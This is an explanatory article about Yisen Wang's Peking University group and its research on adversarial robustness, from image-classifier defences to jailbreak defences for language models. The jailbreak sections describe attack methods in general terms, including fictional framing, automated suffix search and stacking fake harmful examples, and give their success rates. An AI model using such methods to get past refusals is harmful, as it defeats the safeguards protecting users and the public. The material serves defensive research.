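# Yisen Wang's research group at Peking University and its influence on robustness research

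## Who belongs to the group, and what problem did it start from?

Yisen Wang is a machine learning researcher at Peking University in Beijing. From about 2019, Wang and his students and co-authors published methods for making image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck") resist pictures that someone has altered to fool them. In 2023, several of them began studying large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the prompts that trick these systems into giving help they should refuse. The group is informal and consists of Wang, students Wang has supervised alone or with others, and a handful of researchers elsewhere who have repeatedly written with Wang.

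The main reason to follow this group is that it worked on the robustness of both image and language models, so readers can see fairly directly from its papers which ideas carried over from images to text. In both settings, a model works well on ordinary inputs, an adversary searches for an unusual input that makes it fail, and a defender tries to prepare the model in advance. By the time chatbots became popular, researchers had studied the image version for roughly a decade and had a defence, adversarial training, that held up better than most.

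### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. A computer stores a picture as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. Someone who knows a classifier's internal weights can calculate whether raising or lowering each number pushes the classifier towards a mistake, then change all the numbers a little in the harmful direction. A person usually sees the same picture as before, while the classifier may now answer "truck" with high confidence.

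"Slightly" needs a definition, because an attacker free to change anything could paste a truck over the cat, and "truck" would then be the right answer. The usual rule lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most a set budget, written ε (epsilon). This limits the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any one number in the picture. A common budget for small colour photographs is 8 of the 255 steps of brightness, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule is crude, because shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can exceed the budget even though nobody would notice. Researchers keep using it because it is easy to compute with and makes results comparable.

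A toy example shows why small changes to a picture can change a classifier's answer. The classifier multiplies three numbers by the weights 2, −3 and 1, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "truck" if it is negative. A picture of a cat has the values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, so its score is 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the classifier correctly answers "cat". An attacker who can change each value by at most 0.1 lowers the first, raises the second and lowers the third, giving 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The score falls to −0.1, and the answer changes to "truck".

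Each change in that example was small, but they all moved the score in the same direction. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers that can be changed. Even if the weights average only 0.01 in size, changing each number by up to 8 brightness steps can move the score by almost 1. Deep neural networks are much more complicated than a weighted sum, but for small changes to any one picture they often behave enough like one for the same arithmetic to work.

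### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights until its average error on a set of examples is small. Adversarial training means training the model on adversarial examples generated against it during training, so that it learns to resist them. The standard way to write this is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

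Here x is a picture, y its correct category, θ the weights, f the classifier those weights produce, and δ the attacker's change to the picture. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change to each picture that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the trainer picks the weights that make the average of this worst-case loss over the training pictures, written 𝔼, as small as possible.

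To see the difference this makes, suppose the toy classifier's loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), a common choice, where s is the score for "cat". The trainer has to choose between the old weights and a smaller set, 1, −1 and 0.5.

| Weights | Score, original picture | Loss, original picture | Score under attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.474 | −0.10 | 0.744 |
| 1, −1, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.493 | 0.20 | 0.598 |

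Ordinary training selects the first row because its loss on the original picture is lower. Adversarial training selects the second, which has a slightly higher loss on the original picture but still gives the right answer under attack. Real networks tend to show the same trade-off, usually losing some accuracy on unaltered pictures when trained adversarially.

You can work out the attacker's best move by hand for a weighted sum of three numbers, but finding the exact maximum for a deep network is impractical, so the training program approximates it. It works out which direction raises the loss, takes a small step that way, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats this perhaps ten times before updating the weights. Ten attack steps mean about ten extra passes through the network for every update, so adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.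 A model trained only on weak attacks may also learn to resist only weak attacks. Much of the group's early research concerns what should happen inside this loop.

Researchers usually measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. If a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and an attack then makes 350 of those answers wrong, its ordinary accuracy is 85% and its robust accuracy is 50%. The figure means little unless the attack is named, because a weaker attack changes fewer answers and gives a higher score. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack.

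### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. Some attackers write jailbreaks by hand, often by wrapping the request in a fictional scene. Others use a program to search for text to attach to the request, guided by the model's replies or by its gradients (the same calculation attackers use to decide which way to nudge a pixel). Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe both approaches in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* and call jailbreaks adversarial attacks on language models.

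Attacking a language model is only partly like attacking an image classifier. Words can't be changed by a hundredth, as pixel values can, so a program attacking a language model has to try out whole substitutions. There is also no obvious ε for text, since an attacker can add three paragraphs to a prompt and still have a legitimate prompt. Finally, a classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's reply amounts to compliance.

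In 2023, Wei and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers generally rank adversarial training among the most effective defences against the older kind of attack, but called it "somewhat impractical and ineffective" for language models, given the number of parameters and the amount of data. That judgement helps to explain why the group's own language model defences work on the prompt rather than the model's weights.

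### Wang and the Melbourne co-authors

Wang received a doctorate in computer science from Tsinghua University in 2018, according to the Peking University faculty page *Yisen Wang* (2020). In a profile on a laboratory website, also titled *Yisen Wang*, Wang mentions two research visits abroad, one to Georgia Tech, hosted by Le Song and Hongyuan Zha, and one to the University of Melbourne, hosted by James Bailey. All three hosts co-authored a 2018 paper with Wang on learning from wrongly labelled data.

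Wang supervises students within the ZERO Lab, a larger laboratory at Peking University led by Zhouchen Lin, who also advises some of those students. A later staff page, Peking University's *Yisen Wang*, still lists Wang as an assistant professor who supervises doctorates, with more than 50 papers at leading venues. It gives Wang's research interests as trustworthy machine learning, which includes robustness, graph learning, and the theory of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data.

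It seems fair to credit the early robustness work to two peers, Wang and Xingjun Ma, and their senior colleague in Melbourne, Bailey, at least as much as to a Beijing laboratory. Bailey and Ma are co-authors of six of the seven representative papers listed on the 2020 faculty page, and two of the seven, both from 2019, list Wang and Ma as equal contributors. Four of the seven deal with adversarial examples, and the other three with a different kind of robustness, to wrong labels in training data. Ma, who was never Wang's student, took a doctorate at Melbourne, stayed for two years as a postdoctoral fellow, taught at Deakin University, and is now an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai.

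Ma and Bailey no longer have their main posts at Melbourne. Bailey is now professor and head of the Department of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence at Monash University, according to Monash's *James Bailey*, and the University of Melbourne's *Prof James Bailey* lists only an honorary position. Ma is an honorary fellow at Melbourne, under the name Daniel Ma. The collaboration has continued since these moves. The University of Melbourne's *Dr Daniel Ma* lists a 2026 journal article on why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Wang's current student Yichuan Mo also lists the article and describes it as an extended version of earlier work, which Wang, Ma and Bailey published together in 2020.

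Dongxian Wu also belongs to this early period. Wu is first author on that 2020 paper and on *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, from the same year, which is the only one of the seven papers that Ma and Bailey did not co-author.

### Students and younger co-authors

Yifei Wang is the former student who appears most often in the group's work, though Yisen Wang was not the only adviser. All of Yifei Wang's degrees are from Peking University, including a 2023 doctorate in applied mathematics, for which Yifei Wang names Yisen Wang, Jiansheng Yang and Zhouchen Lin as advisers. An earlier profile on the ZERO Lab site, *Yifei Wang*, lists Lin as head of the laboratory and Yisen Wang and Yang as co-supervisors.

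Yifei Wang joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in December 2023 as a postdoctoral researcher with Stefanie Jegelka, and later moved to Amazon. *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing the numerical representations that search systems use, lists Yifei Wang at Amazon's AGI lab in San Francisco and notes that the work dates from Yifei Wang's time at MIT. The name is common, but Jegelka is a co-author of the paper, so the Amazon researcher is almost certainly the former Peking University student.

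Yichuan Mo joined the ZERO Lab in September 2022 with a bachelor's degree from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Mo is Yisen Wang's doctoral student and expects to graduate in June 2027. Like the group, Mo moved from adversarial training for image models to jailbreak defence.

Zeming Wei, first author of the 2023 jailbreak paper, was an undergraduate when it appeared. Wei entered Peking University in 2020 and moved to its School of Mathematical Sciences a year later. Wei's first paper with Yisen Wang and Yifei Wang, on adversarial training, was accepted in early 2023. The jailbreak paper came out that October, during Wei's term as a visiting student at the University of California, Berkeley. Wei's single list of "Advisors & Senior Co-authors" includes Yisen Wang, Yifei Wang, Jegelka and Meng Sun, a professor at Peking University.

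Sun probably became Wei's doctoral supervisor after Wei graduated in 2025, though this is unconfirmed. On a home page from that summer, Wei lists two of the university's elite doctoral programmes among the talent programmes, and Sun co-wrote three of the five preprints selected there. Yisen Wang co-wrote the other two. Sun's background is in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check that software behaves as intended, and Peking University's *导师介绍* (2025), a guide to supervisors, includes the safety of large models among Sun's topics. Wei has also published on robustness and jailbreaks without Yisen Wang. One such paper, on a faster jailbreak attack, is by Wei and Yihao Zhang alone and is not the group's work.

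The evidence on a few others is limited. Ang Li was at Peking University when the 2023 jailbreak paper appeared, and also co-wrote a later preprint on jailbreak defence with Wei and Yisen Wang. Mo counts Qi Zhang and Mingjie Li among the "labmates" at the ZERO Lab but doesn't say who supervised them. In *Jingtong Su 苏敬童*, Su recalls doing research with Yisen Wang, and separately with Jason D. Lee, as an undergraduate at Peking University. Su is now a doctoral student at New York University, working with Julia Kempe on the robustness and safety of large models.

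## What did the group add to adversarial training?

Wang and co-authors tested most of their image defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their usual test was projected gradient descent (PGD), the same step-and-trim attack that adversarial training uses. PGD-20 takes twenty steps, while the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a weaker attack, makes the full allowed change in one step. Most of the group's early figures come from PGD, and later tests with stronger attacks showed that many of those figures were too high.

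### Starting with weaker attacks

Trainers lacked a good way to tell how close the attack inside the loop came to the worst permitted change. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an original picture x⁰ and an altered version xᵏ, it is

$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\langle x-x^k,\,g\rangle=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\rangle$$

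Here g is the gradient of the loss at xᵏ, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add the results". The result estimates how much more the attacker could raise the loss by moving to the best permitted point, assuming the gradient stays the same. A result of zero means that no further increase is possible under that assumption.

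For the toy classifier with weights 2, −3 and 1, the cat picture with a score of 0.5, and a budget of 0.1, FOSC is about 0.23 before the attack. It falls to about 0.14 after the attacker moves each value by 0.05 in the harmful direction, and to zero at the full 0.1. In this simple case, zero means that the attacker has found the worst permitted picture. In a deep network, it may only mean that the attack has stopped making progress.

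Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 and sorted the attacked test images into twenty groups by FOSC. The closer a group's FOSC was to zero, the fewer of its images the network classified correctly. They also tracked FOSC over 120 epochs (passes through the training data). PGD converged more easily at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. They took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early in training. When they used FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards, the final network was more robust. They suspected that training on very hard examples too early keeps a network from learning useful features, but they did not determine the exact mechanism.

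Their training method, which they called Dynamic, turns this into a schedule. At epoch t, the program stops attacking a picture once its FOSC falls to

$$c_t=\max\left(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\,0\right)$$

With their CIFAR-10 settings, c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100, the threshold is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100. Cai and colleagues had already proposed going from easy attacks to hard ones in 2018, by gradually raising the number of attack steps. Wang and colleagues objected that extra steps can overshoot, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

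They also proved that training converges to within an error proportional to the FOSC the attacks reach. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave, roughly a single rounded peak, within each picture's permitted range. Deep networks may not meet this assumption, so the proof supports the method but doesn't guarantee convergence in practice.

On WideResNet, a network used in much of this research, the schedule raised accuracy under the PGD-20 attack from 45.8% to 48.70%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.3% to 85.03%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the true category's score and the highest score among the other categories, accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 47.27%.

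### Giving misclassified pictures more weight

Standard adversarial training attacks every image and treats them all alike, including those the model misclassifies before they are altered. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested whether it should.

The group trained an 8-layer network that classified 87% of its training pictures correctly, then compared the 13% it got wrong with an equally large set it got right. When they retrained the network and left the misclassified pictures unattacked, robustness dropped sharply. Leaving the other set unattacked made little difference. Attacking the misclassified pictures with the weaker FGSM instead of PGD also had little effect, but changing the loss on those pictures had a clear one. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to the original and altered versions of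 a picture improved robustness, and it helped more on misclassified pictures than on correctly classified ones.

The resulting method is misclassification-aware adversarial training, or MART. Its loss for a picture x, with altered version x̂ and true category y, is

$$\ell=\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(\hat x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the categories, and p_y is its probability for the true category. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. BCE, the "boosted cross-entropy", is −ln p_y(x̂) − ln(1 − q), where q is the largest probability the model gives to a wrong category on x̂. It gets smaller as p_y(x̂) rises and as q falls. λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 5 in the main experiments.

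The last factor does the weighting. A picture whose true category gets a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, while one at 0.2 has a weight of 0.8. Suppose there are three categories, with the true one listed first:

| | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, original picture | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |
| Probabilities under attack | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 |
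| KL divergence | 0.241 | 0.092 |
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Penalty with λ = 5 | 0.120 | 0.368 |

The attack changes the model's output more on picture A, but the penalty for picture B is about three times as large. A smooth weight also avoids a hard cut between "right" and "wrong", which would be difficult to optimise.

For picture B, the penalty pulls the answer under attack towards the original, wrong answer, while the BCE term pulls it towards the true one. Wang and colleagues reasoned that getting such a picture right under attack may be too hard, so a stable answer is a more realistic goal. *A3T* (2022), which proposes a different treatment of misclassified pictures, notes that MART has the side effect of surrounding a misclassified picture with new samples of both the true category and the wrongly predicted one.

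The main alternative to MART at the time was TRADES, a 2019 method that applies a similar penalty with the same weight for every picture. On ResNet-18, a small network, MART reached 55.57% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack, against 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for standard adversarial training. On a larger WideResNet, the best figures during training were 58.56% for MART, 56.40% for TRADES and 52.68% for standard adversarial training. Some of the improvement came from the BCE loss, since robustness also fell substantially when Wang and colleagues replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy and kept the extra weight on misclassified pictures.

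### Perturbing the weights as well as the pictures

Adversarial training also suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data falls late in training while robustness on the training data keeps rising. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter documented the problem in 2020. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) observed it in a network that, after 200 epochs, resisted attacks on 84% of its training pictures but only about 43% of test pictures. Test robustness had peaked at epoch 103, shortly after they cut the learning rate (the size of each weight update) to a tenth.

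To see what had changed, the group shifted the network's weights slightly in random directions and measured the loss on adversarial examples generated for the shifted weights. Before the peak, the loss barely changed, so its surface around the weights was flat. After the peak, the surface grew steadily sharper. Earlier researchers had looked for this pattern but missed it because they reused adversarial examples made for the unshifted weights, which underestimates the loss.

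Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) makes flatness part of the training goal. It adds a second attacker, who changes the weights θ by an amount v:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{v}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i'),y_i\big),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|$$

The constraint applies to each layer separately. In the main experiments, the limit γ was 0.005, so a layer's weights could change by at most 0.5% of their size. For each batch of images, the program builds adversarial examples, moves the weights one step in the direction that most increases the batch's loss, computes the training update at the shifted weights, and then removes the perturbation. This adds about 8% to training time.

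A rough intuition for why AWP works is that a network can memorise a training picture by fitting its weights to it very precisely, and a small worst-case change to the weights spoils that fit. To keep the loss low, the trainer has to find weights that still give good answers after the change, and these are more likely to rely on patterns that also occur in test pictures. Wu and colleagues also made a formal argument, using a statistical bound in which the expected error under attack is at most the training error, plus the average rise in error when random noise disturbs the weights, plus a term they treat as constant. AWP reduces the worst-case rise, which is at least as large as the average.

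A flat loss surface isn't enough to make a network robust. With γ at 0.02, the surface was flattest and the gap between training and test robustness was smallest, but only because the network had become less robust on both training and test data. Random perturbations were a poor substitute for adversarial ones because they had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the surface as much.

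On CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.44% to 54.73% at the last epoch. If training stopped at its best point, the gain was smaller, from 52.79% to 55.39%. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting, and reports that large weight perturbations lower the best robustness.

### The students' papers

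Yifei Wang and co-authors, including Yisen Wang, gave another explanation for robust overfitting in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023). They treated adversarial training as a game between a trainer and an attacker. They argued that cutting the learning rate lets the trainer fit finer details while the attacker stays as strong as before, and that the trainer then memorises fragile features that don't carry over to test pictures. This would explain why the peak in Wu's experiment came so soon after the cut. They proposed restoring the balance by restraining the trainer or strengthening the attacker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that robust overfitting disappeared on CIFAR-10 under a different change to the game, a bilevel formulation in which the attacker and trainer pursue different objectives.

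In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), Zeming Wei, Yiwen Guo and Yisen Wang looked instead at what the network learns. Some features are shared by several categories, such as wheels, which both cars and trucks have. They found that a network relies increasingly on shared features until its robustness peaks, then shifts towards features specific to one category as robust overfitting sets in. This is compatible with the game account, since it concerns what the trainer does with its advantage rather than where that advantage comes from.

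Wei's earlier paper with Yifei Wang, Guo and Yisen Wang, *CFA* (2023), addressed unequal robustness across categories. A model with an overall robust accuracy of 50% can have 70% on one category and 20% on another. Training settings that help one category can hurt another, so CFA automatically gives each category its own, including the attack budget and the strength of the penalty.

Yichuan Mo's first paper in this line, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), extended this work to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. Mo and co-authors found that these networks needed pre-training and the optimiser stochastic gradient descent for adversarial training to work well. Robustness improved further when they randomly dropped the gradients from some of the network's attention blocks or left some patches unattacked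 during training.

The resulting models are weak by current standards. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes one of them among seventeen additional classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. That model kept 42.3% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, the lowest in the set, although most of the others are newer.

The most recent of these papers, *Generalist++* (2025), by Yisen Wang, Mo and co-authors, addresses two problems with adversarial training: lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, and poor resistance to kinds of change absent from training. The method trains several copies of a network, each on its own task, such as ordinary accuracy or resistance to one kind of attack. Later in training, it averages their weights into a single network and periodically sends the average back to the copies. The loss of accuracy on unaltered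 pictures is large across the field. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. On average, the robust models were 12 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary model, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

### What stronger attacks did to the early figures

A defence can look good because the attack used to test it fails for an avoidable reason. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two such reasons in PGD. Its step size is fixed, and its usual loss can have a gradient close to zero when a model is very confident, which gives the attacker little information about how to change the input.

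Croce and Hein's replacement, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth uses random search and needs no gradients. A picture counts as robust only if none of the four changes the answer. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points.

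Two of the group's members helped to re-examine its methods. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), including Bailey, tested 17 defences on CIFAR-10, all variants of WideResNet. The table gives robust accuracy for seven of them. The AWP model in the table builds on RST, a method that adds 500,000 unlabelled pictures to the training data.

| Training method | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
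|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.45% |
| Dynamic (2019) | 51.40% | 42.90% |
| Standard, stopped early | 55.80% | 52.34% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.54% |
| MART | 55.84% | 50.94% |
| RST, extra data | 61.99% | 59.56% |
| AWP with RST, extra data | 63.45% | 60.05% |

The 2019 schedule performed worst. It had previously led standard training by six points but now trailed it, and it was also less accurate on unaltered pictures. FOSC has remained in use longer than the method. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for testing robustness, includes a FOSC threshold among its preliminary checks.

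MART's drop under AutoAttack matters more because MART had seemed to beat every rival. It fell below both TRADES and plain adversarial training with early stopping. Wu and colleagues found the same order in their own tests, where MART scored 51.10%, standard adversarial training scored 52.60% at its best checkpoint, and TRADES scored 53.08%.

Even with extra training data, MART did not keep its lead under AutoAttack. The MART paper reported 65.04% accuracy under attack for MART with 500,000 unlabelled pictures, against 63.10% for RST. But RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, lists a MART model of the same design at 56.29% and RST at 59.53%.

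MART had passed the usual checks for misleading results, including one in which an attack that uses no gradients did no better than PGD. Ma and colleagues describe a subtler fault that such checks can miss. An attacker tries to lower the true category's score and raise a rival's, but if the gradient of one score is much larger than the other's, the attack moves in the wrong direction. They did not count MART among the six defences most affected, though its gradients were more unbalanced than those of two of the six. The BCE term may be partly responsible for the imbalance, but this is a guess.

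AWP held up much better under AutoAttack, improving every method that Wu and colleagues combined it with. Robust accuracy rose from 52.60% to 54.04% for standard adversarial training, from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES, and from 51.10% to 54.23% for MART. In 2020, AWP ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard both with and without extra training data.

The best figures are now far higher. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. MeanSparse scores 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, and Bunzel treats it as the most robust model, but it is second on the leaderboard because an attack adapted to its design lowers its accuracy to 73.10%.

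Much of the progress since AWP seems to have come from data and computing power. The leading model is a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. Among entries trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, the best scores 58.09%, less than two points above AWP's 56.17%.

Further scaling may not close the remaining gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the leading model, estimates that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern AI chips. People score only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because the attack changes roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fits.

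## How did the group carry these ideas over to language models?

Wei and colleagues thought adversarial training was largely impractical for language models because the models are so large. The attacks are also slow to generate, because automated ones can take hundreds of passes through the network, compared with about ten for an image.

The group's first two language model defences change only the prompt. In-Context Defense (ICD) adds a few ready-made examples of refusals. Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) searches for protective text while a simulated attacker tries to defeat it, so it resembles adversarial training more closely than ICD does.

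### In-Context Defense

Language models tend to imitate examples in their prompts. If a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually translate the fourth, with no change to its weights. ICD uses the same tendency to encourage refusals:

1. The developer collects a few harmful requests, for instance from a public test set.
2. The developer puts each request to a safety-trained model, with no attack attached, and keeps the refusals.
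3. The developer places these requests and refusals at the start of every conversation, as if they were earlier turns.
4. The model reads them before it answers the user's query.

The same examples work for every user, and their topics don't have to match the query. Wei and colleagues used only one or two, which added at most about 2% to the running time.

They tested ICD on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, two safe examples cut the success rate of one automated attack from 60% to 4%, but that of another only from 59% to 48%. They also ran adaptive attacks, which took the safe examples into account when searching for a way past them. Across three open models, two examples cut the average success rate of one adaptive attack from 65% to 40%, and that of another from 67% to 44%.

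An attacker can use examples too, by filling the prompt with harmful requests that a model appears to have answered. Wei and colleagues set the two kinds of example against each other on Vicuna-7B, with these attack success rates:

| Safe examples | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

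One or two safe examples nearly cancel a single harmful one, but ten harmful examples still win more than half the time.

### How many safe examples should be enough?

Wei and colleagues explained these effects by treating the model's output as a mixture of two distributions:

$$P=\lambda P_H+(1-\lambda)P_S$$

P_H produces harmful answers, P_S produces safe ones, and λ is the weight of the harmful part. Safety training makes λ small but probably not zero. They proved that k safe examples are enough if

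$$k\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here "enough" means that the expected harmfulness of the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most ε above that of the safe part alone. Δ measures how much evidence each example provides. If Δ = 2, the safe part is more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the harmful part to produce each refusal, so by Bayes' rule each refusal cuts the odds of the harmful part by at least that factor.

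With Δ = 2, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the bound is (0.693 + 0.010 + 2.996)/2 ≈ 1.85, so two examples are enough. For harmful examples, the formula has 1/λ in place of 1/(1 − λ), which raises the number to five. Wei and colleagues used this difference to explain why their defence needed fewer examples than their attack.

The bound is loose, though. With λ at 0.01, the harmful part can add at most 0.01 to the expected harmfulness before the developer does anything. That is already within the limit of 0.05, so the model needs no examples. Examples matter only once something has made the harmful part much more likely. If its weight had reached 90%, one example would bring it down to 55% or less, two examples to 14% and three to about 2%.

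The theory explains little about how an ordinary jailbreak could raise that weight. It assumes that any request is equally likely under both parts, so the wording of a request can't shift the balance between them. It also assumes that earlier conversation changes only this balance, not the answers each part would give. Finally, it requires every refusal to carry at least Δ of evidence, so the guarantee is the same whichever refusals the developer picks.

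The group's later results count against that last assumption. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues tested ICD's fixed examples against a newer attack on three models. The average attack success rate fell only from 53.4% to 40.6%, and on one model the rate rose from 42.9% to 48.0%.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues provide some independent support for the mixture itself. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (September 2026), they applied the same two-part idea to models that accept pictures as well as text. They recorded the internal activity of one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with different sets of examples in the prompt, and tested how many clusters best described it. They used the Bayesian information criterion, which combines fit with a penalty for complexity, and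 for which lower scores are better. Two clusters scored 96,813, compared with 100,988 for one, 100,323 for three and 104,936 for four.

The two clusters are suggestive, but they come from a single model and could also appear because the prompts contained two kinds of example. They don't show that the model combines evidence by Bayes' rule. Zhang and colleagues also had to adjust the sum of the evidence, because examples on similar topics overlap and count for less than varied ones.

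### Does In-Context Defense make a model less useful?

In 2023, Wei and colleagues reported that ICD did not hurt ordinary performance. On MT-Bench, which scores a chatbot's answers out of 10, GPT-4 improved slightly with two examples, from 8.89 to 9.24, while Vicuna-7B fell from 6.68 to 6.59.

The group's next defence paper, *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used ICD as a comparison and reported very different results. With ICD, GPT-4's score on the same test fell from 9.32 to 6.67 and GPT-3.5's from 8.39 to 5.61. The set-ups probably differed, since GPT-4's score without any defence differs too. Still, drops this large are hard to reconcile with a defence that doesn't reduce performance.

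Zhang and colleagues measured a much smaller loss. ICD lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average on standard tests from 72.1 to 71.6. Adding eight safe examples to every prompt lowered scores more, by between 1.7 and 3.1 points on three models. Their defence therefore adds examples only when a separate detector rates a query as moderately risky. It kept the average at 71.5 and, on one set of text attacks, cut the success rate from 53% to 24%, while ICD cut it to 41%.

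The drawbacks of ICD seem to depend heavily on the model, the examples and the test, and the 2023 paper's general claim was too strong.

### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

PAT replaces hand-picked examples with a short prefix that a program optimises. Call the prefix d, a harmful request x, and the simulated attacker's added text a. The program alternates between two goals:

$$\text{attacker:}\quad \min_a\ -\ln p(\text{comply}\mid d,x,a)$$

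$$\text{defender:}\quad \min_d\ \ \alpha\,\big[-\ln p(\text{help}\mid d,x')\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\big[-\ln p(\text{refuse}\mid d,x,a)\big]$$

In each round, the program first changes the attacker's text to make a compliant answer more likely. It then changes the prefix to make a refusal more likely, while trying to preserve good answers to ordinary questions. For both texts, the program tries whole replacements and keeps one that lowers the loss.

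Mo and colleagues ran 100 rounds with 25 harmful requests and 100 ordinary questions that people had typed into Bing. The resulting prefix is 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and reads like gibberish. The developer puts the same prefix before every user's prompt.

The number α sets the balance between usefulness and refusal. Suppose the program is comparing two prefixes, with these invented probabilities:

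| | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing the harmful request | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability of the right answer to an ordinary question | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Loss with α = 0.1 | 0.215 | 0.372 |
| Loss with α = 0.5 | 0.655 | 0.434 |

The program selects prefix A, which produces refusals more reliably, when α is 0.1, but switches to prefix B, which produces more helpful answers, when α is 0.5. Mo and colleagues also found in their tests that a smaller α improved robustness but made ordinary answers worse, and they compared this to the trade-off in adversarial training for images.

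PAT resembles adversarial training in other ways too, but in adversarial training the attacker maximises the same loss that the trainer minimises. In PAT, each side minimises its own loss, so Mo and colleagues call it "min-min" optimisation. Text that makes compliance more likely usually makes refusal less likely, but the text that most increases the chance of compliance isn't necessarily the text that most reduces the chance of refusal.

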